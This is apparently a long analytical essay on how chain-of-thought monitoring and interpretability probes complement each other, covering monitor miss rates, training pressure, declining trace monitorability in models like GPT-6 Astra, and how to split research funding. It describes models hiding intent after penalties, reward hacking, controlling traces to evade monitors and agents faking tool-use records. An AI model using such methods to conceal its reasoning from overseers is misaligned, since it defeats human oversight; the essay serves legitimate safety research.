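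Correlated misses also make the random sample overstate how often the probe catches cases, because the sample includes only cases that the reviewer would recognise. If the probe misses 20% of all cases, the reviewer misses 30%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the developer would measure a catch rate of 93% when the true rate is 80%.

Few studies have measured how often probes and text monitors miss the same attacks. For the Anthropic system, *AI safety at the frontier* describes their errors as "somewhat uncorrelated", and combining them let fewer attacks through than using either alone. In the Google DeepMind results, the probe and Flash share some weaknesses, since both did worst on newly generated jailbreaks and second worst on multi-turn conversations. In a mix with equal numbers of all five kinds of attack, the probe would miss 16.5% and Flash 11.5%. Multiplying these rates,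 which assumes that the misses are independent across the whole mix, suggests that 1.9% of attacks would get past both. If the misses are independent only within each kind of attack, the figure rises to 2.7%, because the two monitors tend to do badly on the same kinds. It could be higher still if they also tend to miss the same prompts within a kind.

The closest evidence on reasoning traces is Angdembay and colleagues' finding that a probe's scores had almost no correlation with a language-model judge's scores on 144 traces. This is promising only if the probe is accurate, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with the judge's.

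Two text monitors can also disagree. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 judged the safety of its own conversations just after replying. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. Self-assessment takes little compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more tokens. A developer could use it instead of a probe to screen traffic, which would reduce the need for interpretability as a way to save compute.

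Giving a monitor more information can make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning trace. This differs from Guan and colleagues' finding that monitors given everything generally did best. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the result or give the number of records in the comparison.

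The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Its choice of reviewer was limited because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. If reading a plausible trace can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct verdict, a developer could have one reviewer judge the actions alone and another judge both the actions and the trace. A probe adds a third kind of evidence, although the activations it reads come from the same model that wrote the trace.

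### Keeping one signal out of training

Developers might want to use a detector for training as well as monitoring, by lowering the reward whenever it flags something. Baker and colleagues studied this in 2025 with a monitor that read reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarises their finding that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour but taught the models to hide their intent.

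A model can avoid such a penalty by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it intends. The detector used in training can't distinguish the two, because its flags become rarer in both cases, but a detector the developer kept out of training may be able to.

Suppose a model cheats in 1,000 of 10,000 runs. A trace monitor flags 800 of them and a probe flags 700. The developer then trains against the trace monitor until it flags only 80. If the model now cheats in only 100 runs, the probe should flag about 70. If it still cheats in 1,000 runs but has mostly stopped writing about it, the probe should still flag about 700. Even a probe that catches only 30% of cases would distinguish the two outcomes, with about 30 flags in the first and 300 in the second. A probe too weak to add much as an alarm can therefore still help show whether training reduced the cheating or hid it, provided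 that training hasn't changed how well the probe works.

That condition may not hold. Training changes a model's activations even when it doesn't penalise probe flags, so a probe fitted beforehand may stop detecting the property it was fitted to detect. A fall from 700 flags to 70 could then mean less cheating or a probe that no longer works. The developer can check whether the probe still works by running it on coding tasks that can't be done honestly, like those in Guan and colleagues' suite.

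OpenAI does not use its misalignment monitors to set the reward in training. NDTV Profit reports that when a training sample triggers a monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* explains that reading a model's reasoning to find its goals works only if training puts no pressure on that reasoning. Under this policy, the developer gives up a direct way to train the misbehaviour out.

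Goodfire has made the opposite choice. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which it published in September, describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that in November the company used signals from probes as part of the training reward. In one test, models solved mathematics puzzles with access to an answer file they had been told not to open. With ordinary rewards they learned to open it almost every time, but Goodfire says its method sharply reduces cheating. The models were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

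A developer who trains on a probe in this way can no longer treat the absence of a flag from the probe as independent evidence of good behaviour, but can still use the reasoning trace as a check. The two programmes raise each other's value here because the developer can train on one signal and check with the other. The signals are not fully independent, however, because the activations that a probe reads also help produce the trace. Training on the probe could therefore change what the model writes.

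A developer can also put pressure on a signal without including it in the reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking monitor flags during reinforcement learning and using them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. A developer that trained 20 versions of a model and kept the one with the fewest flags might be choosing the best-behaved version or the one whose misbehaviour was hardest to see. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every training sample, but it grows with the number of versions compared. A signal not used to choose the version would again help to tell these two cases apart.

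## How the relation changes when less reasoning is written down

Faithfulness checks, trace labels and comparisons between traces and activations all depend on models writing down much of their reasoning. In late 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what they write. Both changes weaken trace monitoring directly, but their effect on the value of interpretability depends on how much of the trace remains.

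### GPT-6 Astra's traces

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using Guan and colleagues' suite and a few newer tests. At most trace lengths, monitors that read the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol, whether or not they also saw the actions. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. Reading the trace still worked much better than reading actions alone.

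Most of the decline came from shorter traces. Astra often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and it wrote empty or nearly empty traces more often than Sol. On several tests, including coding tasks that can't be done honestly, the gap between the models largely closed when both wrote at length. The gap remained on a test of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. On the health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of that opinion.

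A faithfulness check based on a model's internals would help most when the trace is long and its argument is plausible but incomplete, because the developer gets no sign that anything is missing. With an empty trace, the developer can at least see that the monitor had nothing to read.

### Doing without the trace, and controlling it

Researchers track two proxies for monitorability. The first, no-trace capability, is the difficulty of the tasks a model can do without writing any reasoning. The higher it is, the less the model needs to write its reasoning down. The second, trace controllability, is how often a model follows instructions about its written reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. A model with high controllability could choose what to leave out.

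Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task leading models can complete without writing out their reasoning has doubled roughly every year. AISI's December results suggest a much larger jump. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those results, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without written working. The earlier models AISI tested reached 6 minutes at most. That increase is about 2.7 doublings, or nearly three years of progress at the rate Ward and colleagues measured. However, the two sets of tasks differ, and AISI had cautioned when Astra came out that its estimate might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

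Ordinary progress in pretraining pushes no-trace capability up. Developers measure that progress by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token)).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity and some changes of architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability. Since lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, developers can't easily avoid this effect by leaving out a particular technique.

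Controllability has risen even faster. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that none followed instructions about its trace more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* also reports that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in a small open model by more than a factor of ten. Six months later, the Astra system card gave these figures for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

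| Model | Share of traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one test, models were told to think about anything except the question, which asked what official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". GPT-5.5 and Sol named a possible answer in their traces. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question required only recall, so the trace could be useless to a monitor without making the task any harder for the model.

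The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, so the reassuring result from March doesn't hold for all models. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Both proxies are indirect. Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol when instructed to, but Инк, a Russian business outlet, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, greater control over the trace did not make evasion more successful. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

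OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations has been trace monitoring, with the trace kept out of the training reward. He says OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", and attributes the decline to the two trends above and to agents now mixing reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Pachocki sees great value in combining trace and activation monitoring, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

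The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output and needs no labels or monitor. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, for example through compression or training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. A trace can be informative about an answer without revealing a motive for it, so the experiment would be worth repeating on Astra's health questions, where the stated reasons looked sound.

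### The dispute over recurrent depth

In the week of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looping, in which a token goes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. If a model has L layers and a block of k layers runs r times, each token passes through

L + (r − 1)k

layers. A model with 60 layers and a 20-layer block that runs three times has an effective depth of 100. The extra passes produce no text, so a calculation that once had to go through the trace may fit into a single forward pass. The attraction is cost. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

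OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki said the company's current models, including Astra, have a depth of computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring reasoning traces may get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

Before that reply, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had written that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, if the report was true. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". But several experts in Kahn's article worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

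The public evidence doesn't settle how much looping contributed to Astra's decline, though the critics' concern about precedent doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve no-trace reasoning, so looping could have contributed. AISI's figures are far above the earlier trend, which suggests a cause beyond a normal year's progress, but that cause could equally be an unusually large improvement in pretraining or the model having already seen the problems. draganover asks all leading developers to publish how their models' no-trace capability varies with perplexity. If Astra did much better than expected from its perplexity, that would point to looping or some other change. A cleaner test would be to train a looped and an ordinary model on the same data to the same perplexity, then compare what each can do without a trace.

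### What monitors recover from continuous states

Recurrent depth in Astra shortens the reasoning trace but doesn't replace it. In more extreme designs, the model reasons in a few vectors that it feeds back into itself. Ferreira and colleagues compared how well monitors detect the use of a hint in models that write out their reasoning and in models that don't.

All the models were versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One wrote its reasoning as text, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in vectors. CODI learned by imitating a model that writes its reasoning. SIM-CoT learned the same way but also had to store one written step in each vector. The hint was a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020", and it was always correct. Because the original models used hints at very different rates, Ferreira and colleagues first trained them all to rely on hints.

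A separate monitor was trained for each kind of evidence. Text monitors read the answer along with either the written reasoning or a translation of the vectors into text by the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. Probes read activations at the answer tokens. The table gives average AUROCs on questions like those in training and, after the arrow, on a different dataset. The first figure in each pair is calculated from the reported change between datasets.

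| Model | Monitor reads | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer only | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit lens | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
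| SIM-CoT | Logit lens | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

In mathematics, the written trace helped because it often contradicted the answer. The last calculation did not match the final answer in 79% of hint-driven cases and 4% of the others. Without a written trace, the logit lens recovered most of the lost accuracy and a probe recovered slightly more. On common-sense questions, a model can argue plausibly for almost any answer, and the chosen option was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of hint-driven cases. When the researchers created a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in those cases with reasoning from a random example, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

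Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to internals than on whether the model wrote its reasoning. For behaviour like using a hint, a probe can largely replace the trace. But hint use is easy to probe for, since it affects the answer tokens directly and researchers can label it by removing the hint. A plan to sabotage a project next week may leave little sign in the current answer. The experiment also used small models with induced behaviour, and none of them had recurrent depth.

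### Three possible futures for the trace

Suppose a developer must decide, each time a monitor finds nothing wrong in a trace, whether to accept that result or investigate by other means. Suppose also that an internal check could reveal whether the trace leaves out something important. An investigation costs $40. Accepting the result when the trace is incomplete costs $100 on average, allowing for the chance of harm. Let s be the share of traces that are complete.

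Without the check, the developer has to treat all the traces alike. Accepting every verdict costs 100(1 − s) per trace, and investigating every one costs 40. With a perfect check, the developer investigates only the incomplete traces, at a cost of 40(1 − s). The check is worth the difference between this and the cheaper of the two other policies:

| Complete traces | Best cost without the check | Cost with the check | Value of the check |
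|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 95% | $5 | $2 | $3 |
| 60% | $40 | $16 | $24 |
| 10% | $40 | $36 | $4 |
| 0% | $40 | $40 | $0 |

**If traces stay informative**, the check finds few omissions. Above 60%, the check is worth 60(1 − s), so better traces make it less valuable and the two are substitutes. The traces still help interpretability researchers label many doubts and plans and find the tokens where these occur. Probes also still save money in a cascade.

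The check is worth most if traces become partial, because the developer should neither trust every trace nor ignore them all. Below 60%, its value is 40s, so the relation reverses and the two become complements. When few complete traces remain, the check saves few investigations, and making more traces complete would make it more useful.

The turning point depends on the stakes. If accepting a verdict on an incomplete trace cost $1,000 instead of $100, the check would be worth most when only 4% of traces were incomplete. For dangerous tasks, internal checks could therefore be most valuable early in the decline, while nearly all traces are still complete. Real checks fall well short of this ideal, and a partial trace can mislead a monitor. In the AISI simulation that Exame reported, adding the full trace made the monitor miss more violations, though nobody has shown that omissions in the trace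 were the reason.

As models write down less of their reasoning, researchers need checks more but get fewer labels from the written reasoning. If models write down a suspicion in 600 of 1,000 cases today and in only 50 of 1,000 in a later generation, researchers lose more than nine-tenths of their examples. The remaining examples are also less likely to resemble the cases a probe has to find, where the model has the suspicion but doesn't write it down.

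If models stop writing down their reasoning, researchers have no traces to check for faithfulness or to label. Developers who train against a probe also lose the trace as an independent signal. Interpretability tools may then be more valuable than ever, but as a replacement for trace monitoring, used alongside monitoring of the model's actions.

People who investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face have described how much they would lose if agents wrote down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the team was "heavily reliant on chain-of-thought" and found it hard to understand the behaviour of so many agents even with the traces. Some of the agents had faked records of their own tool use. Greenblatt argues that agents able to reason at length in activations could have used such fakes to build an elaborate false account of events without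 revealing the deception in their written reasoning. Parv Mahajan, who also worked on an independent investigation, called legible traces "extremely useful". Wildeford told Kahn that the traces were one of the only ways to reconstruct what happened.

Outside investigators would depend much more on the developer's cooperation if they had to rely on interpretability instead of written reasoning. Anyone with a transcript can read it, but investigators need the model's weights or stored activations to use a probe.

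### Would tools built on readable traces keep working?

A replacement has to work on models that reason differently from the models researchers used to build it. Ferreira and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. On common-sense questions, moving to a new dataset lowered probe AUROC by 0.05 for the model that wrote its reasoning, by 0.17 for CODI and by 0.25 for SIM-CoT, whose probe ended near chance. The losses were small in mathematics. This test was easier than the one developers would face, because each model had its own probe. The experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on a model that writes its reasoning would work on one that doesn't.

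Changes in architecture can also make probes harder to use. A probe for an ordinary transformer reads one activation per token at a chosen layer. In a looped model, that layer produces a new activation on every pass, and the property the probe detects might appear on the first pass, the last or neither. Researchers would need new labelled examples to find out, but reasoning traces supply fewer of them when less reasoning is written down.

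Less informative traces may also make a model's activations harder to interpret. When Bakker and Anwar applied their training to models with undamaged traces, both trace monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe replies. If training a model to write more informative traces also makes its activations more informative, a loss of written reasoning could weaken both kinds of monitor at once, and interpretability would be a less reliable backup than it seems.

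Developers can test whether a probe still works without written reasoning while readable traces still exist. They could run one model on the same tasks with long traces, short traces and none, using labels that don't depend on the trace, such as a planted hint or a deleted test. If the probe caught 80% of cases with long traces and 75% with none, they would have some reason to expect it to keep working as models write less down. If it fell to 30%, its results on today's models would be weak evidence of how it would perform as a replacement for reading traces. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because a model trained from the start to reason in its activations may behave differently from one that usually writes its reasoning but has been prevented from doing so.

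## How complementarity bears on splitting effort

Developers and funders have to divide money and staff between chain-of-thought monitoring and interpretability before they know how much of its reasoning a future model will write down. A simple mathematical model can separate the effect of complementarity on this split from the effect of that uncertainty. Its numbers are invented, so it is useful for finding which assumptions matter but not for setting a budget.

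### A model of the split

Let x be the share of effort that goes to trace work, with the remaining 1 − x going to internals work. The value of the split is

V(x) = 2√x + √(1 − x) + k√(x(1 − x)).

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the effort produces only twice the value. The 2 reflects an assumption that trace work achieves twice as much as internals work for the same effort. The last term is the extra value the two programmes create together. By the cross-effect test, a positive k makes them complements and a negative k makes them substitutes.

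At the best split, moving a little effort from one programme to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative of V to zero and multiplying by 2√(x(1 − x)) gives

2√(1 − x) − √x + k(1 − 2x) = 0.

With k = 0, this simplifies to 4(1 − x) = x, so x = 0.8 and the best split is 80% of effort on traces and 20% on internals. With k = 2, x ≈ 0.61, so the best split is about 61/39. The interaction moves effort towards internals because the joint term is largest when the shares are equal.

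Now suppose that traces lose all their value with probability one half, and that the interaction disappears with them. Internals work keeps its own value either way, so the expected value is

½V(x) + ½√(1 − x) = √x + √(1 − x) + (k/2)√(x(1 − x)).

Swapping x and 1 − x leaves this expression unchanged, and it is largest at x = 0.5. The best split is 50/50 whether k is 0 or 2, so complementarity does not affect it. The split is even because the risk to traces halves the expected return on trace work, making it equal to the return on internals work. The split would also be 50/50 if the joint work kept its value after traces lost theirs, because the only change to the expression would be k in place of k/2.

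Other probabilities give different splits:

| Chance that traces lose their value | Best share for traces, k = 0 | Best share for traces, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 61% |
| 25% | 69% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% | 33% |

In the bottom row, complementarity raises the share of effort that goes to traces. A funder who expects traces to fail should move some money back into trace work after learning that the two programmes are strong complements.

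### Paying for both, and for the work between them

Complementarity changes the loss from neglecting one programme more than it changes the best split. With k = 0, putting all effort into traces gives a value of 2.00, 11% below the best possible 2.24. With k = 2, it still gives 2.00, but the best possible value is 3.16, so the loss is 37%. Smaller departures from the best split reduce the value much less. With k = 2, an 80/20 split loses 4% and a 50/50 split loses 1%.

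The pull towards equal shares comes from assuming that the joint term is symmetric. If a few interpretability researchers could supply all the faithfulness checks that a large trace programme needs, a joint term of k × x^0.8 × (1 − x)^0.2 would fit better. This term is largest at 80/20, so the best split stays at 80/20 however strong the interaction is. Nobody has estimated k or the shape of the joint term for these two programmes.

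In the model, joint value also arises automatically whenever both programmes have staff. In practice, someone has to do the joint work. If that work is a third activity whose share z produces a value of √z, while traces and internals still produce 2√x and √y, the best split is about 67% for traces, 17% for internals and 17% for joint work. A funder who pays for two large programmes that never exchange data may get almost none of the joint value.

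Researchers can work jointly by building shared datasets. The lie-detection group Cadenza Labs is running a competition with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and NDIF, a facility for research on the internals of large models. Red teams receive a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 in compute and possibly a further $15,000 to build datasets of lies that models tell in their own words. Blue teams then try to detect the lies. The organisers want to know how much access to weights and activations adds to tools that use only text. If they publish results for text alone, internals alone and both together, other researchers could use them to estimate the interaction for lie detection.

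Some funding rules could discourage complementary tools. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years, for detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models. The funder wants interpretability tools that outperform baselines with no access to model internals. This is a sensible test for a tool meant to replace a text monitor, but a probe that fails it can still be useful if it catches lies that the monitor misses. A fairer test for a joint system would compare the benefit of adding the probe with that of adding a second text monitor at the same cost.

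Researchers also need traces and activations from the same runs, which outsiders can rarely get for leading models. Pachocki says OpenAI has hidden raw traces from users since o1-preview, mainly to protect the traces from pressure to look acceptable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on them. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the user interface also left out up to 80% of reasoning summaries on long simulated cyberattacks. A developer could give vetted researchers both traces and activations without showing raw traces to its customers.

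Mixed teams are the third form of joint work, and there is a little evidence that developers want them. In its job advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment, CoT Monitorability*, OpenAI asks for a deep interest in model behaviour, alignment or interpretability. The person hired would join a group whose monitors are already used on the company's largest reinforcement learning runs.

### Where the next researcher should go

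The best split for the whole field is a poor guide for a funder who controls a small part of it. Suppose 30 people work on traces and 70 on internals, and a funder who thinks the best split is 61% traces and 39% internals can pay for ten more. Dividing the ten in that proportion would leave traces with 33% of the field. Hiring all ten for trace work would raise the share only to 36%, far below the 61% target. With k = 2 and no risk that traces lose their value, the next person adds about 2.7 times as much value in trace work as in internals work. If that risk is 75%, the advantage almost disappears.

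To use this reasoning, a funder needs to know how many people work on each programme, and the public figures are rough. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives these estimates in full-time equivalents:

| Research agenda | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 |
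| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |

The interpretability categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. But comparing trace work with reverse engineering alone gives it a share between 5% and 50%, and including the rest of interpretability could only lower that share. In the model, trace work was therefore scarcer than interpretability work in 2025 unless traces had at least an even chance of losing their value.

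That conclusion is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so it could easily have missed engineers who run monitors inside companies. Many interpretability researchers have aims unrelated to overseeing reasoning models, such as removing dangerous knowledge from AI systems. Counting all of them as staff for internals work in this model overstates how well staffed that work is.

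Publication counts also suggest that interpretability gets more effort than monitoring. An automated classification of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 put 657 in interpretability and 53 in monitoring of any kind. These counts leave out preprints and company reports, where much of the work on reasoning traces appears. Interpretability also started earlier. The interviewer Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* ranks it among the three largest categories of technical safety research.

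There is even less evidence about how money is split between the two programmes. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* announced about $40 million for 21 research areas but gave no amount for any single area. It marked practical uses of interpretability and research on whether models hide messages in their traces as favourite topics. It also grouped activation probes with methods for making models reason more in words, under model transparency. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that 86% of the roughly $34 million recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund went to AI, but does not break down the AI share. The Frontier Model Forum recommends investing in monitorability research without naming a sum. No public figures show how developers divide their money or computing power between the two programmes.

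The broad categories may also hide shortages within them. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind calls the interpretability of reasoning models "extremely neglected". Most methods analyse a single forward pass, but a reasoning model runs thousands and picks each token partly at random. Editing one thought can push the model into text it would never have written itself. A funder could accept that interpretability as a whole is well staffed and still hire the next interpretability researcher to work on reasoning models. Joint work with chain-of-thought monitoring is also most likely here, because the researcher has to study the reasoning trace and the activations together.

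### Readable traces now, better tools later

Work that needs readable traces is urgent if those traces may disappear. This work includes labelling doubts and plans, comparing faithfulness checks with known cases, and testing whether probes keep working when a model writes less. If traces have a 20% chance each year of becoming too uninformative for such a project, delaying it by a year reduces its expected value by a fifth. In a 2025 talk, Korbak urged researchers to use the opportunity while it lasts and to try to extend it.

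Interpretability has the opposite timing problem, because work on a tool that takes years to build must start long before anyone needs it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped in 2025 for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to a blog post from Apolo. If such a tool takes five years and chain-of-thought traces stop being useful after two, starting today leaves three years without either, and every year of delay adds another.

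A long lead time is a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to expect less from the investment. Suppose a developer cares about the next ten years. Trace work pays off for T years, until traces stop being useful, and internals work pays off only after a delay of L years. Leaving out the interaction, the total value is

2T√x + (10 − L)√(1 − x),

and the best share for traces is 4T² / (4T² + (10 − L)²).

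| Years that traces stay useful | Years before internals tools pay off | Best share for traces |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 39% |
| 2 | 8 | 80% |

In the last row, traces still get most of the effort even though they will soon be useless, because interpretability tools would arrive too late to help for long. This result depends on the ten-year horizon, and a developer who looked further ahead would put more effort into interpretability. It also depends on the type of tool. Probes already work in production, so their delay is close to zero, but Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer expects the most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what models think, to be reached before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems.

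Google DeepMind's team wants to have a replacement for readable traces in time, but finds it "highly unclear" which of today's latent reasoning models resemble the ones that will matter. This limits how much useful preparation researchers can do now. They may learn something from any such model, but a large programme built around the wrong design could waste most of its effort.

Saving data from today's models helps on both timetables and takes little storage. For 100,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each, the text would take up about 4 gigabytes, while the activations at a single layer would take up about 16 terabytes, assuming 8,192 numbers per activation and two bytes per number. If a developer keeps the text and the model's weights, it can run the text through the model later and recover almost the same activations at any layer. The labels are harder to recover, so developers should record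 outcomes, deleted tests and the results of removing hints while the original environments still exist. These records will be less useful if tools trained on them fail on models that reason differently.

Funders can't rely on the field to adjust in time. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely move together, and one tends to lag the other by years. If traces lose much of their value within two years, a grant programme that waits for a clear trend could pay for trace research just as the traces become uninformative.

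### What the disagreements are about

Nanda, Pachocki and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, were among Korbak's co-authors on a 2025 paper that recommended more research on monitoring traces. The four disagree mostly about how long traces will last and how much interpretability can achieve, and hardly at all about whether monitoring and interpretability research help each other.

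Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, wants better tools for monitoring internal states so that safety depends less on reasoning traces. He argues that written reasoning became common because it improves performance, so companies will probably drop it if another method works better. The text also can't capture everything, since the forward pass behind each token does a lot of computation that is never written down. After a July 2026 workshop on trace monitoring, Potts objected that participants expected rapid progress in AI but took comfort in how bad today's models are at deceptive reasoning.

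In the model, this supports a high chance that traces lose their value. If that chance is 75%, internals would get 80% of the effort without an interaction and 67% with k = 2. But Potts has little confidence that existing interpretability tools will be enough. If internals work were only half as productive as the model assumes, the best split without an interaction would return to 50/50. An urgent need for better tools justifies more spending only if the spending is likely to produce them. Potts also considers trace monitoring useful today, and the most urgent call for other investment applies only if the field depends on bans on unwritten computation.

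Shlegeris, who raised the objection about "neuralese" in the comments on Nanda's essay, also doubts that traces will stay readable, but he doesn't conclude that the funding should go to interpretability. Redwood studies AI control, which tries to get useful work from models that may be hostile, and until then it had assumed in this research that trace monitoring was unavailable. Control measures that don't rely on traces are a third option, which the two-way split leaves out. Suppose traces have a 75% chance of losing their value, internals work is half as productive as before, and these other control measures are twice as productive as internals work. Without interactions, the best shares are then 17% for traces, 17% for internals and 67% for the other measures.

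Shlegeris also doubts that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people that the model is deceptive. Google DeepMind's team takes nearly the opposite view. It wants to use interpretability to establish whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, and to build a case rigorous enough to justify serious action. The team thinks this is feasible because it requires evidence about one incident, not proof that a model is safe in general. A real case in which evidence from internals changed a sceptical outsider's mind would do more to settle the disagreement than another detection score.

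In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural methods will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Interpretability tools make errors, and models pack many concepts into the same activations. Nanda still wants a portfolio of imperfect defences, with interpretability as evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. He calls trace monitoring "lower-hanging fruit" for early transformative systems, which fits the model's assumption that trace work is more productive. Diminishing returns are enough to justify funding both. Funding both doesn't require a positive k, because detectors with different errors can be valuable together and still be substitutes.

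A different use of interpretability does depend on traces. Nanda's team wants interpretability researchers to help keep traces monitorable, which in the model would lower the chance that traces lose their value. At a 50/50 split, cutting that chance from 50% to 40% raises the expected total by 10% when k is 0 and by 13% when k is 2. Complementarity makes protecting traces more worthwhile because losing them would also destroy the joint value.

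Korbak, now at OpenAI, wrote after GPT-6 Astra's release that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now". That could be a reason to put more effort into protecting traces or into building a substitute. OpenAI has a reason to do both, because The Stack quotes its commitment not to accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

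In the model, a developer with no substitute for traces loses 80% of the total value if traces fail, assuming k = 0 and an 80/20 split between traces and internals. With a 50/50 split, the loss is 67%. A developer who wants to avoid that outcome could maximise the expected logarithm of the value, which gives large proportional losses more weight. If traces have an even chance of failing, the best split is then 28% on traces and 72% on internals when k = 0, and about 31/69 when k = 2. Korbak's point is therefore a strong argument for hedging, provided that internals work can produce a substitute in time.

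Of these positions, only Pachocki's call to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with interpretability depends mainly on k being positive. He suggests training monitors at scale with direct access to a model's internals, and hopes to make traces more informative by learning how different training objectives interact. If such monitors work well, k could be large, and a developer that kept its trace and interpretability teams apart would lose much of the benefit. But if a monitor became so good at using activations that the trace added nothing, the two programmes would be substitutes. OpenAI could test this by training the same monitor on traces alone, on activations alone and on both, then repeating the comparison as each source improves.
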